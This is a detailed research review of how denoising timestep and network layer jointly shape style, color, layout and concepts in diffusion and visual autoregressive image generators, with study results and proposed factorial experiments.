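Cohen, Nir and Shamir (2024), in *Conditional Balance*, examined a much larger grid, consisting of all 70 self-attention layers of SDXL at every timestep. They generated pictures of one object in ten painters' styles, five per style, with the outline held fixed. For each layer and timestep, they summarized each picture by the means and standard deviations of its activations and calculated

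G = (average distance within a style) / (average distance between styles)

A low G means the layer's activations group the pictures by style. They repeated this with five objects and ranked the layers at each timestep.

The ranking of layers for style depended little on the timestep, which suggests that the layers most sensitive to style stay much the same throughout generation. This doesn't show that style is equally important at all times, because a ranking only compares layers with one another. If every layer became twice as sensitive at t = 700, the ranking would not change.

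Cohen and colleagues then tested the ranking by copying a reference style into selected layers only. Using the top 30 layers instead of all 70 barely changed the average style score (0.489 versus 0.492) and raised the match with the prompt from 0.310 to 0.323. Copying the style into the lowest-ranked layers worked worse than choosing layers at random. The ranking therefore identifies layers that can control style, though this test did not vary the timesteps.

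They did vary both timestep and layer for structure, using ControlNet, an add-on that makes a picture follow a given outline, and applying its input for a smaller share of the timesteps. When they shortened the input to the middle of the U-Net, the pictures hardly changed until it covered about 30% of the timesteps, and they lost the outline abruptly between 30% and 10%. When they shortened the input to the decoder layers, fine contours loosened gradually while the broad structure remained. This difference suggests that timestep and layer interact, but the evidence comes from example pictures.

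*Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (Dong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to repeating MATTE's analysis. It used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an add-on that accepts a picture as a prompt, and introduced the picture only during certain timesteps or only in certain blocks of the network. When added in the coarse blocks, the picture imposed its layout and content and overrode the text. Its style came through mainly at intermediate timesteps, and its layout and colors at the start. These results support MATTE on the coarse layers and on early color, but place style later in denoising.

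It did not measure the two axes together. To build their method, Dong and colleagues multiplied a weight for the timestep by a weight for the block:

λ(t, ℓ) = λ_time(t) · λ_block(ℓ)

The block weights are 0.1 for coarse, 0.4 for intermediate and 0.7 for fine, so the picture's weight is seven times as large in the fine blocks as in the coarse ones at every timestep. In a comparison with five other methods, the resulting images received 29.2% of people's preferences, and the runner-up's received 21.2%. Multiplying a block weight by a timestep weight is evidently good enough to be useful, but the study did not compare it with choosing a separate weight for each combination of block and timestep.

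### An experiment that would measure interaction

MATTE's map is also consistent with a product, because each attribute occupies a rectangle in the grid, made from one set of layers and one set of timesteps. The coarse layers change roles during generation, from layout to object, but for any single attribute, all the layers involved share the same time window. With a stronger interaction, an attribute's region would not be rectangular. For instance, color might depend on coarse layers early and fine layers late.

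A factorial experiment, which varies both factors in all combinations, could detect this. It would start with two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". Ten stages and 16 layers give 160 cells, and the stages could cover equal ranges of log SNR instead of equal numbers of steps. Changing one cell at a time would probably have too little effect, since Zhang and colleagues found that even a change to all the layers in one stage may not visibly alter the picture. The experimenter could instead assign one of the two prompts to every cell at random, generate a picture, and record whether the car is blue. After many pictures, the model to fit is

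log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ w(ℓ, t) x(ℓ, t)

where p is the probability of a blue car, b is a constant, and x is 1 in cells with "blue" and −1 in cells with "red". The weight w(ℓ, t) measures how strongly that cell influences the color. Because every cell contains one layer and one stage, no group gains an advantage from its size.

If layer and timestep do not interact, every layer has the same profile over time and differs only in overall strength. Each weight is then a product u(ℓ) · v(t), which leaves 25 free parameters instead of 160. If the full table predicts new pictures better than the product does, there is an interaction. With 2,000 pictures, the standard error of each weight would be about 0.045 at best, so the experiment is practical. Repeating it for posture, object and style would give four tables in all to compare with MATTE's map.

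*LOCUS* (2026) offers a partial template, although it studies a model that produces an image piece by piece instead of by denoising. It also uses prompts that differ in one word, and it reports how often changing certain layers and steps flips the attribute. A color flip counts only if the picture otherwise stays similar, so a plain blue frame isn't counted as a blue car.

Even random prompts would show only where text can steer the image. Researchers test what a layer has computed with activation patching, which *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes as a common way to identify specialized layers. They run the model on two prompts and copy a layer's activations from one run into the other. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* applied this method to lettering in images, using SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3. It varied the starting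 timestep only after selecting the layers, so it can't show whether different layers would have worked better at a different timestep.

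## Timestep and layer in transformer-based generators

Layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net can be grouped by the size of the image grid they work on, with layout and objects in the coarse layers and color and style in the middle ones. In most diffusion transformers, every layer works on a grid of the same size. For a 512×512 image, all 57 blocks of FLUX.1 work on the same 1,024 image positions. Layers can still specialize by depth, but only if they learn to during training.

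### Telling an autoencoder the timestep

*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α. Each autoencoder covers all timesteps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues used a separate one for each timestep of a U-Net. The autoencoder receives the timestep through the same kind of rescaling and shifting that diffusion transformers apply to their own features, starting from PixArt-α's values.

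Providing the timestep slightly improved reconstruction. On held-out data, the average squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944. These are averages over all 28 blocks, so they don't show whether the timestep matters more at some depths than at others.

Huang and colleagues also saw the features change abruptly at the step where contours appeared in the image, and they suggest that denoising may switch between two modes. They illustrate this with an example and don't compare blocks, so early and late blocks might switch at different steps.

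### What a transcoder is

A transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict the output of a block's feed-forward network from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it receives. Researchers can then trace how a feature in one block raises or lowers the activation of a feature in a later one.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trains transcoders for the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that makes an image in four steps. In these blocks, image tokens and text tokens have separate feed-forward networks and exchange information only through attention, so each block has one transcoder for image tokens and one for text tokens. Both receive the timestep in the same way as Huang and colleagues' autoencoders.

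Mazur and colleagues retrained the transcoders of blocks 6 and 12 without the timestep to see whether it was necessary. The table gives the squared error as a share of the output's variance, and the average number of active features per token.

| Stream and block | Error with timestep | Error without | Active features with timestep | Active features without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6 | 0.283 | 0.306 | 138 | 126 |
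| Image, 12 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 192 | 202 |
| Text, 6 | 0.0088 | 0.0174 | similar | slightly more |
| Text, 12 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 23 | 109 |

Leaving out the timestep makes almost no difference in the image stream, but in the text stream it doubles the error in one block and requires almost five times as many active features in the other.

Image features may still depend on the timestep. The feed-forward network has no timestep input of its own and computes the same function at every step, so only its input changes. In the text stream, the prompt is the same at all four steps, so much of this change probably comes from the block's own scaling and shifting. A transcoder that receives the timestep can undo this adjustment and reuse the same features, while one that doesn't has to combine more features to reproduce each adjusted version.

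Image tokens, by contrast, go from noise to a picture. The tokens themselves probably carry enough information about the noise level for different transcoder features to respond at different steps without any extra signal. Mazur and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to compare which image features are active at each step.

The size of the effect in the text stream may also be misleading. FLUX pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text examples were padding, and little besides the timestep may vary between padding tokens. The small gains on PixArt-α are consistent with the image-stream result, since that model's blocks carry only image tokens.

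### How the prompt's influence fades across blocks

Mazur and colleagues then traced which earlier features and inputs contributed to 20 image features at each of the four steps. The text stream supplied 89.9% of the total contribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. By the last of four matched noise levels, the image stream's share had reached 93.9% in FLUX.1-dev but only 63.9% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the prompt's influence lasts longer in some transformers than in others.

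The change varied with depth. For target features in block 12, the number of connections from the text stream fell sharply in shallow blocks and more slowly in deeper ones. Connections from the image stream grew mainly in blocks 0, 1 and 4 to 7, while blocks 2 and 3 contributed almost nothing at any step. If timestep and layer acted independently, the text connections should have shrunk by the same proportion in every block. The uneven decline is some evidence that the two interact, although the analysis covers only the first 16 blocks and counts connections instead of measuring their effect on the image.

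The interventions varied one axis at a time. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none of 36. These text features had therefore lost their influence by the last two steps, but editing the image features might still have worked.

In another test, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two reflection features, one at a time, at every step. When suppressing the feature in block 11 removed or weakened the reflection, the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of 44 pictures. For a similar feature in block 12, it stayed intact in only 18 of 48. Neighboring blocks can therefore represent a concept differently even though they work at the same resolution. Nobody repeated the reflection test at separate steps, so it's unknown whether the block that works better changes during generation.

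### A separate time embedding for every layer

Normally, all layers receive the same timestep embedding, and each converts it into its own scale and shift. In *Three Creates All*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this works well when a sampler takes only three to six steps. Each step then covers a wide range of noise levels, but the network receives only the noise level at the start of the step.

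One experiment ran a small U-Net trained on CIFAR-10 with few steps, gave it many different stated times, and compared the results with a finer 61-step run. The best-matching time usually lay inside the interval that the step covered. When the comparison used the activations of individual layers instead of the output, the best time differed from layer to layer.

Cai and colleagues therefore froze the network, learned a separate embedding for every layer at every step, and trained these embeddings to reproduce the path of a slower sampler. As a control, they learned one embedding per step and used it in every layer. The table shows FID on CIFAR-10 with the DDIM sampler.

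| Steps | Ordinary embedding | Learned, shared by all layers | Learned, one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.36 | 15.60 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 67.40 | 10.43 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 49.66 | 6.81 | 3.02 |
| 6 | 36.08 | 5.18 | 2.87 |

At three steps, the shared embedding alone provides 88% of the total improvement, so most of the problem is that the whole network receives an unsuitable time signal. Separate embeddings still cut the remaining FID by two thirds.

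The method also works on a transformer. On DiT-XL/2, a class-conditional model from Peebles and Xie, separate embeddings reduced FID from 108.08 to 15.75 at three steps and from 34.36 to 4.13 at six. But the layer-by-layer sweep and the comparison with a shared embedding come from the U-Net, so the transformer result doesn't show how much the separation between layers contributed.

It's also doubtful that the learned embeddings represent different times. Two directions account for 97% of the variance in ordinary timestep embeddings. The learned ones can point in any direction, so they can give a layer scaling and shifting that no real timestep would produce. A better test would let each layer choose its own time but use only the ordinary embedding for that time. If this recovered most of the gain, it would be reasonable to describe the layers as running on different effective times. Even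 then, that description might apply only to very short runs, because the best time for the output approached the true one as the steps got smaller.

### Concepts by layer, scale and position

Visual autoregressive models are closely related to diffusion transformers but don't use noise. They generate a tiny grid of image tokens, then progressively larger grids that add detail, up to full size, with the prompt available throughout. All the transformer blocks work on the same grid at a given scale, so scale and depth are separate axes, as timestep and depth are in a diffusion transformer.

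In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored every combination of layer, scale and position by how much information it took from a concept's words through attention. They averaged the scores over many prompts and selected the top 5%. They then replaced the text with a neutral version, such as "a person" for "The Batman", at only those combinations. The table shows CLIP similarities for Infinity, one of the models they tested, averaged over 500 prompts.

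| Combinations changed | Similarity to the concept | Similarity to the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The controls make this stronger evidence than the single pictures the U-Net map is based on. It isn't clear, though, why a nearly identical prompt at random places damages the background so much.

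The selected set for a concept was stable, with an average overlap of 89.6% between random seeds and 83.7% between prompts. Overlap means the number of shared combinations divided by the number in either set. The overlap between different concepts was only 4.4%, close to the 2.6% expected for two random selections of this size.

That low overlap doesn't establish that concepts use separate places at the earliest scales, where Jiang and colleagues found 94.7% of the concept signal. Infinity's first two grids contain 1 and 4 of the roughly 2,500 positions across the ten scales used here, so they can make up at most 4% of a selected set. Two concepts could share every combination in those grids and still have an overall overlap of about 2%.

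Jiang and colleagues also compared the axes by fine-tuning Infinity to stop producing nudity. A detector found 211 cases before fine-tuning. Afterward, it found 159 when they chose what to update by scale alone, 96 by layer alone, 87 by layer and scale, and 75 by all three axes. Using layer and scale together worked better than using either alone, but this doesn't show that the important layers change from one scale to the next.

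### Replacing the prompt between scales

Shahabadi, Namazi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *ATLAS*, ran the nearest equivalent of prompt switching. They generated the first few scales in Infinity with one prompt and the rest with another, keeping the tokens already produced. They then checked whether the finished image was more similar to the one generated from the first prompt alone or the one generated from the second alone. They used ten pairs of prompts for each property.

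In color and texture, the result was closer to the second prompt's picture when the switch came after the second scale, but closer to the first prompt's when it came after the third. For object identity, the same change occurred between switching after the fourth scale and switching after the fifth. In style, the result was about equally close to both pictures when the switch came after the second scale.

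Color also came early in the U-Net map and in the study by Sammani and colleagues. Texture's early appearance is more surprising, since Infinity's third grid is only 4 by 4. But the texture prompts concerned materials, and changing the material can affect much of a picture even if its fine pattern appears later.

The similarity measure may exaggerate the gap between color and object identity. A picture made with a prompt switch keeps some layout from the first prompt. If the two prompts differ only in color, that layout could outweigh a successful color change in the measure. A change of object should alter the measure much more. Asking a vision model whether the car is blue would avoid this problem.

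Shahabadi and colleagues also tested whether attention during generation could predict which of two finished pictures would fit the prompt better. For left-right and similar relations, attention in layers 9 to 16 predicted the better picture 72.9% of the time, compared with 64.1% for layers 1 to 8. For color, the earlier layers did better, at 62.7% against 56.5%. Depth therefore matters here too, but because these figures combine several scales, they cannot show whether the best layers change during generation.

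### How far scale can stand in for timestep

Scale and timestep both run from coarse to fine, and the frequency calculation gives a rough conversion. A grid 8 positions wide can represent waves with up to 4 cycles across the picture. In a pixel-based diffusion model making images 512 pixels wide, such waves rise above the noise at an SNR of about

4² / 80² = 0.0025

Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this is 23% of the way through generation. Infinity's fifth grid is 8 by 8, so by this conversion the object identity in its images settles at a similar point.

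The conversion covers only spatial detail. A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, while an autoregressive model keeps its earlier tokens and can only add corrections on top. A strong, fine pattern can also emerge early in denoising, but a coarse grid can't show it directly. The order in which features become fixed in one kind of model is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about the other, but the step by which a feature is fixed doesn't transfer.

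A comparable test would give randomly chosen prompts to different layers and noise levels of a diffusion transformer, as in the experiment proposed for U-Nets. PixArt-α would be the easiest model to use, because each block receives the prompt through its own cross-attention layer. In FLUX, the text tokens change from block to block, so the experimenter would have to patch activations in the text stream, with the same noisy image in both runs. The experimenter would also need to control the summary of the prompt that FLUX sends to every block along with the timestep.

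The test should include Jiang and colleagues' random and bottom controls, plus one that keeps the selected layers but shuffles their timesteps. If shuffling had no effect, layer alone would explain the result. Running the same prompt pairs through Infinity and asking the same yes-or-no questions about the finished pictures would show whether color is determined before object identity in both kinds of model.

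## Why studies disagree on when style is decided

Experiments so far have placed style at almost every point in generation. Sammani and colleagues found that a new style has to be added to the prompt very early to take effect, and Agarwal and colleagues traced style to the first 40% of the timesteps. Tinaz and colleagues were most successful at changing style when they edited activations in the middle of generation. The common view that style is decided late comes in large part from image editing, where adding a style partway through generation tends to preserve the layout. In the two editing studies most relevant to that view, "late" refers to an earlier point than the word suggests.

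### A styled prompt that begins after the first few steps

In *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) wanted to restyle a picture without changing its content. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps, starting with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of person" and switching to a styled one partway through. They use "style" broadly, to include building materials, weather and facial expressions. Using "a photo of person with smile" from the start produced a different person, while switching to it later made the original person smile.

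They describe this as changing the prompt at the later steps, but those steps make up most of the run. The table shows switches that worked, with SNRs calculated from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule.

| Change | Neutral prompt used for | SNR at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance style | First 10% of generation | 0.014 |
| Red brick, sunset | First 20% | 0.038 |
| Smile | First 30% | 0.090 |

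Switching the prompt after 20% of generation did not work for the Renaissance style. In this example, a painting style had to enter the prompt before that point, which agrees with Sammani and colleagues.

Because the best switching point varied, Wu and colleagues replaced the sudden switch with an adjustable mixture. At each step, the network receives

c_t = λ_t c_styled + (1 − λ_t) c_neutral

where the two c's on the right are the encoded prompts. An optimizer adjusts the 50 weights λ_t to minimize a sum of two losses. One uses CLIP to check that the picture changes in the direction the prompts imply, and the other penalizes changes in content. The researchers learned the weights from five pictures per attribute and could then reuse them on new pictures.

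The optimizer starts from a late switch to the styled prompt, so these weights don't measure timing independently. For people, the initial λ_t is 0 for the first 20% of generation and 1 afterward. For scenes, it is 0 for the first 10% and 1.2 afterward, which goes beyond the styled prompt.

Eleven people compared Wu and colleagues' results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes a model for each edit. DiffusionCLIP did worse on six of the eight edits and better on "sketch" and "Pixar", the only two art styles among them. Wu and colleagues suggest that DiffusionCLIP had an advantage because its model was trained on people, but it had the same advantage for "tanned" and "male", where it did worse. Another possible reason is that art styles needed more influence in the first steps.

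### Style guidance that grows during generation

Shu, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *DreamWalk*, gave the scene and the style separate prompts, each with its own guidance strength. With t running from 1 to 0, the scene's strength falls as m·t, while the style's strength is

max(0, (m/a)(a − t))

Here m is the maximum strength and a controls when the style begins to act. The value of a is above 1 for an "early start", equal to 1 for a "base start", and below 1 for a "late start". The next table gives the style's strength as a fraction of m, with example values of a = 1.5 for the early start and a = 0.6 for the late start.

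| Start | t = 1 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.25 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (a = 1.5) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Base (a = 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Late (a = 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1 |

The researchers tried all three starts on SDXL, adding "van Gogh" to a picture of a cat walking in a field of flowers. The late start gave the picture a smooth oil-paint texture and changed the layout least. The base start changed the cat's pose and the sky, and stars began to appear. The early start changed the layout further and made the stars prominent.

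An artist's name changes a picture's content as well as its appearance, which is one reason that naming a style early disturbs the layout. Stars, for example, are a subject van Gogh painted rather than a way of applying paint. Shu and colleagues also found that guiding a picture toward "Hokusai style" could fill it with waves.

The three starts also differ in overall strength. Averaged over t, the early start in the table applies 0.67m of style guidance, the base start 0.5m and the late start 0.3m. The late start may have had a subtle effect partly because it was weaker overall. Raising m until the averages matched would separate timing from strength. The evidence on timing comes from example pictures, since the paper's user study tested only whether transitions between styles looked smooth.

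### Palette, medium and texture

One explanation for the disagreement is the one that the log-odds calculation suggested, that "style" covers several properties with different timing.

The strongest recent evidence that style is decided early relies on a very broad definition of style. In *Style-Friendly SNR Sampler for Style-Driven Generation*, Choi, Shin and colleagues (2026) count color schemes, layout, lighting and brushwork as style. They switched prompts during generation in FLUX, using styles such as "cartoon" and "minimalist flat round logo". Leaving the style out of the prompt for the first 10% of generation sharply reduced the CLIP similarity between the picture and the style. Naming the style only during that first 10% preserved the style well. But a round logo has a particular composition, so some of these styles would have to form early even if their surface texture came late.

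The 10% mark in FLUX also falls at a different noise level from the 10% mark in Wu and colleagues' experiment. In FLUX, the SNR at that point is about 0.0015, a tenth of the value at which the Renaissance style still worked in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The size of the latents could explain this. At the models' usual image widths of 1,024 and 512 pixels, FLUX's latent contains 16 times as many numbers as Stable Diffusion's, and by the log-odds calculation, a change that affects all of them can settle at a much lower SNR.

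Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned FLUX on reference pictures, raising the share of high-noise training examples (those with an SNR below 0.0015) from about 1.5% to 40%. Similarity to the reference pictures, measured with a vision network called DINO, rose from 0.373 to 0.461. People preferred the new method's style 56% of the time and that of ordinary fine-tuning 35% of the time.

Part of the gain in DINO similarity may come from background color. The supplement to *Style-Friendly SNR Sampler for Style-Driven Generation* tests offset noise, which shifts the noise by the same random amount at every position and so helps a model learn uniform colors. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning raised FLUX's score to 0.451, almost as high as the new method's. The supplement attributes this to the plain backgrounds in many reference pictures, but notes that offset noise works poorly on complex styles.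 In Stable Diffusion 3.5, offset noise gave less than half the new method's improvement.

Other evidence links overall color to the highest noise levels. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a style often misses its colors and backgrounds. Even after fine-tuning on a single black image, the model can't produce a black picture. The cause is a mismatch between training and generation. In training, the noisiest images still contain a trace of the original, with an SNR of about 0.005. An ideal denoiser can easily detect a one-unit shift in all 4,096 values of one latent channel at this level, because SNR · |m|² is about 19, where m is the shift. Generation starts from pure noise, which averages about zero, so the network can treat it as a trace of a picture with medium brightness, which constrains the palette before the first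 step.

It is harder to say when brushwork forms, and "late" is probably too simple an answer, even for paintings. Ordinary fine-tuning of FLUX on a van Gogh painting reproduced its blue tone but not its brushstrokes, although this training concentrates on lower noise levels than Choi and colleagues' method does. If brushwork always formed late, the strokes should have been easier to learn than the tone. But van Gogh's strokes can form long swirls across a picture, so they may behave more like layout than like canvas grain.

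*Free-Lunch Color-Texture Disentanglement for Stylized Image Generation* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for SDXL that takes the palette from one picture and the texture from another. To isolate color, the method encodes the first picture with CLIP and subtracts the encoding of a grayscale copy. It also adjusts the color statistics of the noisy latent directly, but only between 20% and 40% of the way through generation.

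Without that adjustment, the color distance from the reference rose from 5.57 to 8.05, while texture similarity hardly changed (0.74 with it, 0.75 without). The palette can therefore still be changed separately from texture after the first fifth of generation. Qin and colleagues chose the interval to keep the picture close to its original course, not to test timing. Applying the same adjustment earlier or later would show how long the palette can still be changed.

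### The last useful step and the first safe one

Researchers have also measured two different limits. Sammani and colleagues looked for the last point at which a style can still take hold, which makes style seem to be decided early. Wu and colleagues looked for a point late enough to leave the content unchanged, which makes style seem to be decided late.

A style can be added too early or too late to the same picture. In Wu and colleagues' tests, using a new description from the beginning could change the person's identity, while a Renaissance style worked when added after 10% of generation but not after 20%. An editor could conclude that the style should wait until the layout has begun to form, while someone measuring deadlines would find that it has to enter within the first fifth. This difference in focus is the best-supported explanation for the conflict because it follows from the switching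 points.

Small objects show why the two limits need separate measurements. Accessories had some of the latest deadlines in Sammani and colleagues' study, yet Wu and colleagues could not add hats or earrings without changing other parts of the picture. Sammani and colleagues' success rate measures only whether the accessory appears, so a picture of a different person wearing the right earrings would still count as a success.

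### How much style counts

The results also depend on the threshold for success. Sammani and colleagues' judge answered yes or no to "Is the style of the image [style]?", so a faint painted texture may not have counted. Tinaz and colleagues counted any increase in CLIP similarity as a success.

A stricter judge will find an earlier deadline in the same pictures. Differences in strictness can't explain the whole disagreement, because Choi and colleagues averaged CLIP similarities without a pass mark and still found a sharp early decline. But CLIP similarity may not capture fine texture, so their result doesn't rule out later changes in texture.

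### One street at three starting points

Suppose a model takes 50 steps to generate "a photo of a street", and an experimenter switches the prompt to "an oil painting of a street" partway through. (The results here are invented.)

- After 2 steps, the switch produces a convincing oil painting, but with different buildings.
- After 8 steps, it keeps the original street and gives it a painted palette and visible strokes. A vision model calls 55% of such pictures oil paintings.
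- After 35 steps, it leaves a photograph with a slight canvas grain. The vision model never calls it a painting, although its CLIP similarity to "oil painting" rises a little.

The table applies each study's way of judging to these pictures.

| Study | What counts | Likely report |
|---|---|---|
| Sammani and colleagues | At least half of the pictures pass as oil paintings | The deadline is soon after step 8, so style is early |
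| Choi and colleagues | Average similarity to the named style | Most of the style is lost if the prompt changes late, so style is early |
| Wu and colleagues | The style changes and the street stays the same | Step 8 is the best choice, so style can wait until the "later" steps |
| Shu and colleagues | How much of the picture the style changes | A late start adds texture, and an early one also changes the layout |
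| Tinaz and colleagues | Any increase in similarity | Even the switch after 35 steps succeeds |

The example does not explain why Tinaz and colleagues succeeded in the middle of generation. They probably did so because editing activations directly has a stronger effect.

An experiment could test all three explanations by switching the prompt at each step in turn and scoring each finished picture for palette (Qin and colleagues' color distance), texture (their grayscale comparison), medium (a yes-or-no question) and layout (a comparison of its outlines with the original picture's). Running the experiment with both "oil painting" and "van Gogh" would also show how much of the early effect comes from the artist's favorite subjects.
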